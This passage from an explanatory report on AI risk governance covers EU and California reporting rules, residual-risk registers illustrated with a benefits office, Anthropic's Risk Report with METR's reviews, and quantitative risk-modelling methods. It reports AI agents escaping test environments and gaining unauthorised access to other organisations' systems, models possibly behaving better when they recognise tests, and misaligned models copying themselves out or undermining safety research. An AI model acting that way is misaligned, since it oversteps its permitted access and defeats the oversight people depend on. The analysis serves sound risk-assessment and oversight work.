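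The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The graders checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. They took their ideal framework from an earlier paper by one of their co-authors, so a company with a sound but different approach could lose points. The totals are weighted sums of judgements, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages risk twice as well as a company with 17%. The exercise is still useful because Stelling and colleagues published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores (12 companies times 65 criteria). A critic who dislikes the weights can change them and see how the ranking changes, which most companies don't allow readers of a risk matrix to do.

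### The accountability argument, step by step

Supporters of these laws believe that better records will lead to safer AI. For that to be true, several things have to happen:

1. The record contains what an outsider needs to judge the decision.
2. Someone with enough skill and time reads it.
3. That person can find out whether it is true.
4. The company pays a price if the record is false or the decision was bad.
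5. Because the company expects all this, it makes its models safer, and doesn't merely write better documents.

The low grades are evidence that public frameworks often fail at the first step. The EU's Model Reports should do better because the code specifies their contents in far more detail, but only the AI Office sees them in full.

The office's ability to interpret these records depends on its staff. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and 200 in all to implement the Act. They praised the existing staff but said there were few of them, and that nobody was assigned to follow frontier developments and work out what they meant for the office. Officials who don't know what the newest models can do will struggle to judge how large a safety margin is.

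Checking whether a record is true may be harder still. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation, subpoenaed the company and, in November, sued it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld the full range of incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims yet. If they are true, even an attorney general with subpoena power may see mainly what a company chooses to disclose.

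Employees can fill some of that gap, especially where a record leaves out dissent. SB 53 bars companies from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law when those staff have good reason to do so. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. An engineer whose "Very high" rating was left out of the final matrix could therefore report the omission to the attorney general if the danger was grave enough.

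SB 53's maximum fine is much smaller than the EU's. Its main duties apply only to companies with revenues above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Bad publicity may matter more than either fine, since companies compete for researchers and customers who read about safety failures.

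There is hardly any direct evidence that these reporting duties make models safer. Nobody has compared the safety of similar models with and without them, and doing so would be difficult because the same few companies face the same laws. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect use of the surgical checklist while deaths barely changed, which is a reason not to assume that reporting improves safety.

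### When documents stand in for safety

The accounting scholar Michael Power described this problem in general terms in *The Audit Society* (1997), which studies the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. He argued that auditors can rarely inspect the quality of the work itself, so they inspect the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then makes that system easy to audit. The audit reassures the public but may reveal very little about the work. When something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

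Power described two ways this can go badly. Sometimes the paperwork becomes separate from the work. For example, the benefits office could state in its annual report that people had reviewed 100% of its letters long after the caseworkers had stopped reading them. In other cases the paperwork displaces the work. If the office made caseworkers write a reason for accepting each draft, writing the reasons might take up the time they need for reading.

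A safety team at an AI company that has to finish a long report before a release date has less time to run tests and a motive to choose ones that produce tidy results. Regulators have a motive to accept the report, because questioning it takes expertise they may lack. Much of what the EU code calls for, such as descriptions of processes, responsibilities and resources, is what Power would expect an auditor to request.

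His objection is strongest against records that describe procedures, and weaker against records that an outsider can check against what actually happens. The benefits office can't easily turn the share of planted mistakes that caseworkers catch into a formality if someone else plants them. Random test samples and stated conditions of failure are also harder to turn into a formality, and the AI Office can request access to a model and run its own tests. Singer and colleagues accept that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

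Even if Power's argument is right, records made before an accident are also useful afterwards. California's lawsuit calls the most prominent of the summer's attacks, on the AI platform Hugging Face, entirely foreseeable, but people often say this after an accident. A dated risk assessment can show, without relying on people's memories, whether the company had foreseen an escape from its test environment, how likely it thought one was, and who accepted the risk. This helps a court decide who was at fault, and it shows other companies whether the assessment missed the danger or somebody ignored it.

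### What has to stay secret

The details outsiders need to test a safety claim are often the ones an attacker would want. A report that explains which prompts get past a filter, or which step in building a weapon a model handles well, could help someone do harm. Koessler and Schuett's advice to protect sensitive bow tie diagrams applies even more to full Model Reports. A regulator that collects these reports from every leading company also becomes an attractive target. California therefore restricts reports on internal use to officials who need them, and the EU code provides for a secure channel.

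Both systems respond by giving different readers different versions. This works only if someone checks that the removals are for security, since a company can also cite security to hide an embarrassing result. In Europe, the AI Office can compare the public summary with the full report. In California, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the original for five years. But no official sees the original unless someone asks for it. Independent reviewers can also help. For example, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report with access to examples that the public version left out.

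An agency can publish part of a record and keep the rest secret. Until the benefits office replaces its matching program, it shouldn't reveal that the program fails when two relatives share a name and an address, because someone could use that weakness to obtain a claimant's file. It can safely publish its severity table, its decision rules, the name of the official who accepted each risk, and the fact that two of the five people who rated the Somali letters wanted a higher priority.

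## Recording the risk that remains after safeguards

An official who signs off on a risk accepts whatever remains once the safeguards are in place. Several laws and standards require organisations to assess or record this residual risk, and most organisations do so in a single line of a risk register.

### What the rules require

The older model is ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices, whose current edition dates from 2019. A manufacturer first tries to make the device safe by design, then adds protection such as alarms, and relies on warnings and training last. It has to verify that each safeguard is in place and works, and check whether the safeguard creates new risks. It then compares the residual risk with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is still too high and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may go ahead only if the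 medical benefits outweigh the risk. It also evaluates the residual risk of the whole device and, once the device is on sale, collects information that could prove the evaluation wrong.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which include those that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits. The provider must ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are acceptable. Providers are usually companies, but an office that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name can also be one. Article 9 doesn't state how low a risk has to be, or how to combine the risks from separate hazards into an overall risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated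 products such as medical devices.

Under MANAGE 1.4, an outcome in NIST's voluntary framework, organisations document the residual risks to end users and to anyone who acquires the system. The benefits office could therefore ask its supplier which weaknesses remain in the model and start its own assessment from there. NIST defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Read literally, this leaves out risks that a safeguard has only partly reduced, which are most of the risks in an ordinary register. The definition also works only if risks can be added up, which isn't possible when they are recorded as ranks.

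The standards also differ on what counts as dealing with a risk. In ISO's general guideline, "treatment" includes passing a risk to someone else or accepting it. Ziosi and colleagues exclude both from "mitigation" because neither reduces harm. If the benefits office bought insurance against lawsuits over leaked data, it could record the risk as treated under ISO's guideline. The insurance would protect the office's budget, but a claimant in hiding would be in as much danger as before.

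### One row with two ratings

Suppose the benefits office decides to do something about its data leak, which it rated High with three safeguards in place. The head of IT buys a letter scanner, a program that searches each finished letter for the details of a second claimant. The office then updates the register in the usual way, with one rating before safeguards and a lower one after:

| Field | Entry |
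|---|---|
| Risk | The office discloses one person's data to another |
| Rating before safeguards | Almost certain, Major: Very high |
| Safeguards | Access limit, matching program, caseworker's check, letter scanner |
| Rating after safeguards | Unlikely, Major: Medium |

The head of casework can now accept the risk of a leak without the director's signature. The first rating is for an office without safeguards, where the model can open every file and nobody reads the letters. No such office has ever existed, so nobody can check the rating, and a worse rating makes the safeguards seem more effective.

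The scanner doesn't have to be good to earn the second rating. The team had put each of the leak's three causes at about 4% a year. The scanner reads only letters, so it can't stop a claimant from tricking the model in a chat, but it may catch mixed-up records and pasting errors. If it stops a quarter of those leaks, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls from 11.5% to 9.7%:

1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.097

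If the scanner stops 90% of them, the chance falls to 4.8%. Both figures count as Unlikely, so the entry would be the same for an excellent scanner and a poor one. Canada's fixed deduction for safeguards has a similar weakness.

### What the second rating takes for granted

A safeguard reduces risk only while it is running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of unfiltered exchanges at 133 million. The gap doesn't show that any contractor asked for such help. But Anthropic had published a risk assessment in February without noticing the gap. That assessment listed the filters among the safeguards, and readers had no reason to doubt them. In August, the company revised its conclusion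 for the worse.

A safeguard may be running and still do little to reduce the risk. The head of IT could test the scanner by planting 100 letters that contain another claimant's details. Even if it caught all 100, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3%, because 100 letters are too few to rule out rare failures. The planted letters would also need to resemble real mistakes. Many AI safeguards lack even this much evidence.

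The largest error can come from combining safeguards. Suppose the matching program and the scanner each miss 10% of letters with mixed-up records. It is tempting to multiply:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

On that calculation, only one mixed-up letter in 100 gets past both programs. This assumes that the scanner catches the letters the matching program misses as often as it catches any others. But the matching program fails when two relatives share a name and an address, and the scanner would probably fail on the same letters, because it looks for a second name or address and there isn't one. If all ten letters that the matching program misses are of this kind, the scanner stops none of them, and ten in 100 get through. The caseworker may not catch them either, because they look right to her too.

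Separate tests can't distinguish these cases, because each program would score 90% in both. The office has to run both programs on the same letters and count the ones that both miss. AI companies have the same problem when they use one language model to monitor a similar one. The problem is worse with an attacker, who looks for the one approach that defeats every layer.

Some risks have no row in the register, so no safeguard can lower them and no official accepts them. The office's register, for example, has no row for the risk that a claimant takes the model's sympathetic tone as a promise of money and signs a lease. Even when every row has a rating, the register doesn't show how many risks are missing.

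Finally, each rating describes the risk as of a particular date, and incidents from before that date may come to light later. Anthropic's August assessment describes the situation on 15 July 2026, before it released Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, in transcripts that the first scan had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. All four tests came from the same outside partner, which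 also shows that one faulty assumption can remove the same barrier in several places.

### Ten low risks

Suppose a register contains ten independent risks, each with a 5% chance of happening in a given year, and the organisation calls each of them low. The chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Ten officials could each reasonably accept a 5% annual risk without anyone having agreed to the 40% chance that something goes wrong in a given year if the risks are independent. If the ten risks had a single cause and always occurred together, the chance of a bad year would be only 5%, but that year would bring all ten events. Both cases average half an event a year. An organisation might cope easily with one event every other year but not survive ten in one year, so the overall rating has to reflect how the risks are connected.

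A register that describes risks in words and ranks doesn't support this calculation. One common shortcut is to give the whole system the rating of its worst row, but then a system with a hundred low risks is rated low, the same as a system with ten. Averaging the ranks is worse, because a team could lower the average by adding trivial risks to the list.

Risks of different kinds are even harder to add up. Schmitz and colleagues (2025) compared how AI assessment frameworks combine dimensions such as reliability, fairness and data protection into an overall judgement, focusing on cases where improving one worsens another. The benefits office would face such a trade-off if it stopped the model from seeing the addresses of people in danger. Leaks would become less likely, but more letters might go to old addresses, and a claimant who misses a deadline as a result can lose a month's benefit. If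 different managers own the two rows, one can record a success while the other's risk grows unnoticed.

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to choose in advance its method and criteria for evaluating the overall residual risk, but it doesn't prescribe a formula. The accompanying guidance suggests having experts who did not design the device review all the residual risks together, or comparing the device with similar ones on the market. The benefits office could have someone from another department do such a review in an afternoon, and that person would probably notice how many rows rely on the caseworker's check.

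### Added risk and a moving baseline

Anyone comparing a system with others on the market has to choose a baseline. Many AI assessments report only the added risk, meaning how much worse things are with the system than without it. This is sensible for a single decision, because withholding a model protects few people if a library book already contains the instructions it might give.

The difficulty comes from repeating the comparison. Suppose one letter in 100 reaches a claimant with an error, and each new version of the office's model raises the error rate by 0.2 in 100. Each time, the office compares the new version with the last one and records no material change. After five updates, two letters in 100 are wrong. The office now sends about 600 wrong letters a year instead of 300, but the register shows no material increase.

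When several companies each report only the risk their own model adds, the added risk can go entirely unreported. For example, the chance of a certain kind of attack might be 1% a year, or 2% if the attacker has access to one or both of two equally capable models. Once both are available, each company can truthfully report that its model adds nothing, because the attacker could use the other, even though the risk has doubled. Stelling and colleagues found that several AI companies judge their risks relative to their competitors' in this way.

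An organisation can avoid the problem by also reporting the absolute risk, or by measuring every version against the same fixed date. In the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's August assessment for giving both absolute and added risk. For the benefits office, the natural baseline is the error rate in the year before it had the model.

### Anthropic's report and METR's review

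Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records residual risk at much greater length, in 186 pages. It covers catastrophic harm from misalignment, among other risks. Misalignment roughly means reasoning inside a model that an informed, reasonable person would consider unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles the company trains it to follow. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The report examines eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as by undermining safety research, copying itself outside the company or influencing government decisions.

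Anthropic divides the risk into three parts. In principle, the size of each is the probability of the misalignment, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. In practice, the company describes these quantities mostly in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view of the risk | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm | Likely |
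| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

Anthropic supports the table with three more claims. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that its list of eight pathways is sufficient, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. It concluded that these claims would justify a rating of "very low", the same as in February, but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

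That adjustment is a kind of safety margin, like the one in the EU code. But it makes a one-word rating reflect both the danger from the models and the company's uncertainty about them. A reader who compares only the two ratings can't tell whether the models became more dangerous between February and July or the company became less sure about them.

The argument also depends on whether its lines of evidence are independent. For the second row of the table, Anthropic has four: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It considers misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each line, and "very unlikely" on all four together. Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the lines could fail only for separate reasons. But if models can recognise tests and behave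 better in them, the experience with earlier models and the tests of current ones could both mislead. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment.

The blogger thezvi found a similar connection between the two columns of that row. If misalignment is widespread but unknown, the company has failed to detect it, so the safeguards that depend on detecting it have probably failed too. He therefore rejected the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. He also objected that showing that eight pathways are unlikely doesn't rule out a ninth, particularly when the company designed its defences with those eight in mind. He still agreed with the overall rating of "low".

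The main outside check came from METR in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

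So the company and its reviewers agreed that the risk was low but disagreed on much of the support for that rating. The disagreement matters because AI companies release more capable models every few months. A risk that is low because safeguards work can stay low with a more capable model, provided the safeguards keep up, but one that is low because the model can't do much harm rises as soon as a model can. In the terms of the benefits office's register, METR's reasons would justify a rating close to the one before safeguards, and they offer little support for the claim that safeguards had reduced the risk.

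Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but had not gathered the evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company commented but did not change the review's conclusions. METR disclosed these terms, which readers need to know to weigh the review properly.

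METR had reached similar verdicts before. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of the same model had gained the unauthorised access in January. That happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people have looked for them.

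In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's February assessment, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research as very low. Anthropic had based this rating partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse and poorly framed, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

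Anthropic later rated the same risk as low for its July models. By then METR had far more access, including extensive data that the company had not published. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with the rating, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If they had, a register that recorded only "low" would have been accurate, but its readers would not have learned from it that the warning was due.

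### A fuller row

Engineers in other industries use a longer format for this kind of reasoning called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise recent safety cases for frontier AI because most concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only one part of the argument. They also found a safety case in which test results were the only support for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results established the claim.

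A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision someone has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms the way developers think, so they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way, from the start of development, of collecting evidence about risks. But a team that sets out to argue its system is safe has a motive to look for supporting evidence, so it helps to make the team write down what would prove it wrong.

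The benefits office doesn't need a full safety case for a data leak, but it can borrow the main idea. Here is the same row with the missing information added:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The office discloses one person's data to another |
| Rating with current safeguards | Possible, Major: High. The office has not lowered it for the letter scanner |
| Strength of evidence | Weak. The 4% a year for each cause is the team's estimate, and nobody has tested the scanner and the matching program on the same letters |
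| Assumptions | The model can open only the file of the claimant who has logged in; both programs check every letter; caseworkers have time to read |
| What would lower the rating | The two programs together catch at least 95 of 100 planted mix-ups, including relatives who share a name and an address |
| What would raise the rating | Two confirmed leaks within a year; wider access to files; caseworkers catching fewer planted mistakes |
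| Compared with | The year before the office had the model |
| Next review | 1 September, or within a week of a new model version or any event listed above |
| Accepted by | The director, 10 March |

The rating stays at High because the office has bought the scanner but doesn't yet know how much protection it adds. This gives the head of IT a reason to run the joint test. If the two programs pass, the office can lower the rating, and anyone who reads the row later will know why. Each assumption is specific enough to check during a normal working day. If a developer widens the model's access for a trial, she can see from the register that the change invalidates a rating.

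The longer row takes more time to write, and a team could still fill it with vague phrases. "Strength of evidence: good" would be no use without a reason. An office with 20 risks might keep the full version for those rated High or above, and for any risk whose rating has just fallen below High, because a mistaken rating there would remove the director from the decision. The office also needs one more row for the system as a whole, with its own rating, assumptions and signature. The director is the obvious person to sign it, because no one else is responsible for every risk on the list.

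The people who bear the risk have no say in any of these fields. The director accepts the risk of a leak, but a claimant in hiding would suffer from it. The office could at least tell claimants about the remaining risk and let those in danger ask for letters written without the model. If the supplier replaces the model in June, the head of IT has to reopen the entry that week, and the office should tell those claimants about any change in the rating before it sends the next letter.

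## Attempts to put numbers on the same risks

The benefits office's longer entry still relies on the team's guess that each cause of a leak has a 4% chance of happening in a year. The team had no count of leaks, but it used the guess in its calculations anyway. It could do the same for a catastrophic loss of control. According to one long-standing argument, people can always assign a probability, however poor the data.

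### A probability for anything

Frank Ramsey in 1926, Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s and Leonard Savage in 1954 treated a probability as a measure of a person's confidence, which that person's choices reveal. Suppose the head of IT can choose between two bets. One pays €100 if the office leaks data this year, and the other pays €100 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If the two bets look equally good when 12 balls are red, the head of IT's probability of a leak is 12%. The same comparison works for loss of control, although the winner might be unable to collect the money. On this view, usually called Bayesian, Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty disappears.

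Bayesians require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks a leak has a 60% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening should be willing to pay €60 for each of two €100 tickets, one for each outcome. That person would spend €120 and get back only €100 whatever happened. But the rule doesn't determine which probabilities are right. One person can put the chance of loss of control at one in ten and another at one in a million, and both can be consistent.

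Critics reply that such a number may rest on almost no evidence. Suppose two analysts each put an office's chance of a leak at 4% a year. The first has a year of records from 1,000 similar offices, 40 of which had a leak. The second has only a hunch, and gives it the same weight as a year of records from 25 offices, one of which had a leak. Then the office has a leak. By the standard Bayesian calculation, the first analyst's estimate rises to 41/1,001, or 4.1%, and the second's to 2/26, or 7.7%. The second estimate rises more because it started with much less knowledge behind it.

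A Bayesian can show this difference by giving a range of possible leak rates and saying how plausible each rate is. Experience with leaks will gradually correct a bad range, but there is no such experience with a catastrophic loss of control, so a range for that risk is as much a guess as the single number was.

### Splitting a cyberattack into steps

Dividing a guess into smaller questions, some of which have data, can make it less arbitrary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method for doing this. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The two teams overlap and come mainly from SaferAI.

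The analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence system, and favoured those with a historical record or a likely role for AI. The final nine range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state that steals weapons designs.

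Next, they split each scenario into four factors:

Yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

They also split an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and copying its data, and estimate the chance of success at each stage, assuming the previous one succeeded.

The third step is a baseline for attackers who make little or no use of AI. One scenario is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, aimed at small and medium-sized companies. The analysts estimated 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage:

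10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Estimating the harm from even this relatively well-documented crime required some guesswork. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey reported 56%. But the analysts could check the result. Scaled up to all such criminals, their figures imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, fairly close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. They also tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three.

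To add AI, the analysts choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and ask experts to connect them to the four factors. A typical question is how likely criminals would be to complete a certain stage if a given task were the hardest their AI could reliably do. For the ransomware scenario, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited gave about 50 estimates each. Every estimate included a best guess, low and high values, and a confidence level. The experts then discussed and revised their answers, using a variant of the Delphi technique.

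This can take an expert up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts for the published results on all nine scenarios. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are in question.

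The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. As *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) explains, each run draws one value for every part of the scenario and calculates the outcome, and many runs give a range of outcomes with their probabilities. Murray and colleagues did 100,000 runs. They took every value within a run from the same expert, to avoid mixing one expert's view of the attackers with another's view of the damage.

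### Nine scenarios and a 200-fold range

In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI, and it rose further with a hypothetical AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases across the nine scenarios. The table gives the simulated experts' results for ransomware against smaller companies.

| Yearly damage | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
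|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| With AI that can do every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. On a severity scale with tenfold steps starting at $1 million, that range would span four categories. The analysts compare averages with averages, and on that basis the risk rose. Comparing the most likely value of $103 million with the $102 million baseline would misleadingly suggest that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses and $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher.

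For the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases, sometimes more than ten times larger. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts often gave much lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers. The simulated experts also sometimes assigned less risk to an AI that could do harder tasks, which makes little sense.

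The same problem may partly explain why damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very costly outcomes and lowered the average.

The estimates in this range may be too high because the scenarios assume that defenders don't adapt and that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. They may also be too low, because the scenarios omit entirely new kinds of attack and probably understate extreme losses. The scenarios also don't account for the likelihood that more criminals would join in if attacks succeeded more often. The number of possible connections like this grows quickly as factors are added. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors form ten pairs that might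 be related, and ten factors form 45.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, but defend publishing them because others can then see exactly where they disagree. A numerical forecast is also much easier to refute than a forecast of "significant" harm. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and recorded damage barely changes, something in the model is probably wrong.

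Ranges can also show where better evidence would help most. Suppose the benefits office thinks that between 4% and 6% of its 30,000 drafts contain an error and that caseworkers miss between 20% and 80% of those errors. The number of wrong letters varies by a factor of 1.5 across the first range and by a factor of four across the second. The office would therefore learn more from planting errors in drafts to see how many the caseworkers miss than from testing the model again.

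### Bands from the nuclear industry

For decades, engineers have estimated the probability of rare disasters by breaking them into smaller events and combining the probabilities of those events. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study (1975) did this for nuclear reactor accidents. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapt the method to general-purpose AI. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

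Their method puts more effort than SaferAI's into finding hazards. Assessors take one property of the system at a time, such as its knowledge of biology or its access to the internet, and ask what harm would become possible if that property reached its highest plausible level while the others stayed the same. They look for harm that the system could cause either by failing or by succeeding at something nobody wanted. At the benefits office, the model could misread a rule, or it could be so persuasive that claimants drop appeals they would have won. Assessors then trace each route from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system.

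Wisakanto and colleagues think exact probabilities are the wrong goal where there is no failure record. They use bands that span orders of magnitude and record the assumptions behind each choice. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto's team suggests estimating likelihood by multiplying three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused. The result goes into a risk matrix with ten levels.

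Broad bands reflect uncertainty better than precise guesses do, but multiplying them produces an even wider band. If each of the three probabilities could lie anywhere within a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold band. If the errors are independent and every position in a band is equally plausible on a logarithmic scale, the errors partly cancel out, and the middle 90% of possible products span a factor of about 46. If an assessor who is too optimistic about one probability is equally optimistic about the others, that factor rises to about 500. Whether the errors are independent therefore matters as much here as independence does when an office combines safeguards.

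### Scenario writers and underwriters

Both methods need a scenario before they can produce a number. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose a regular process for producing new scenarios. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again.

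The proposal builds on a US terrorism-insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one, a bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and the instructions even specify the wind. The exercise is good evidence that insurers can price something without precedent. But they estimate only the losses if the attack happens, not its probability, which is harder to estimate.

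Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. Each round moves some catastrophes from the third group into the second. In their mathematical model, under reasonable assumptions about costs, this process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone.

It also makes the estimates depend on which disasters people have thought of. Suppose underwriters expect a $1 billion disaster once in 100 years and a $10 billion disaster once in 500 years. The expected loss is $10 million plus $20 million, or $30 million a year. If someone then thinks of a $100 billion disaster, and the underwriters expect it once in 1,000 years, the figure rises to $130 million a year, even though the world is no more dangerous than before. There may also be a fourth disaster that nobody has thought of.

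Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the two teams independent. One good reason is that vivid details make a story more believable, even though each one makes it less probable. An attack on Atlanta at exactly 11 o'clock on a Tuesday is far less likely than an attack on some American city this year. Underwriters therefore have to decide how broad a class of similar events each story represents, and that choice can change the probability by orders of magnitude. They can also calm exaggerated fears if they find that a frightening story depends on several unlikely steps.

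### Rights and prices

The terrorism exercise and SaferAI's cyber models both measure harm in dollars. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argued in 2025 that risks to fundamental rights can't simply be managed alongside risks to health and safety, though the EU's AI Act expects them to be. A safety engineer can add up injuries and look for the design that causes the fewest, but a right protects each person, even against a policy that benefits everyone else. When an authority interferes with a right, a court usually asks whether the interference was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and it expects reasons that an average doesn't supply.

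Suppose the benefits office saves €2 million a year by using a model that makes more mistakes for Somali speakers. If the office priced each extra mistake at €200, the savings would far exceed the cost of the mistakes. But the Somali speakers could still object that the city has no right to save money by giving them worse service.

The objection has limits, because a city that refuses to put a price on unequal service still trades it against other goals when it sets a budget. The Somali speakers might also never be able to prove their case without a count of mistakes in each language, so the objection is stronger against pricing a violation than against measuring how often it happens. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for bias.

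### Rating the knowledge behind a number

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven and others take a middle position. They would keep probabilities but also rate the strength of the knowledge behind each one. They call knowledge weak when, for example, the data are poor or experts disagree, which are similar to the criteria used in schemes for marking uncertain risks on a diagram. The two analysts who both said 4% could then have different ratings beside that number, one strong and one weak.

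The rating can also affect the decision. Aven suggests that a probability just under the limit is good enough only when the knowledge is strong, and that a probability based on weak knowledge should carry little weight even if it is far below the limit. By that rule, the office is right to keep its data leak at High until it has tested the letter scanner, even though the estimate of 9.7% is just under the 10% limit. Assessors can disagree about the strength of knowledge too.

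### Choosing without a single forecast

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for long-term problems such as climate policy. Analysts compare a few options across many possible futures, often thousands, without first deciding how probable each future is. They look for an option that does reasonably well in most futures, find the conditions under which it fails, and try to improve it.

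Suppose the benefits office doesn't know how many errors the next version of its model will make. It can send drafts unchecked, pay €100,000 a year for a quick read that catches half the errors, or pay €300,000 a year for a full comparison with the case file that catches 90%. Each wrong letter it sends costs €200. The table shows the total yearly cost in thousands of euros. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same future.

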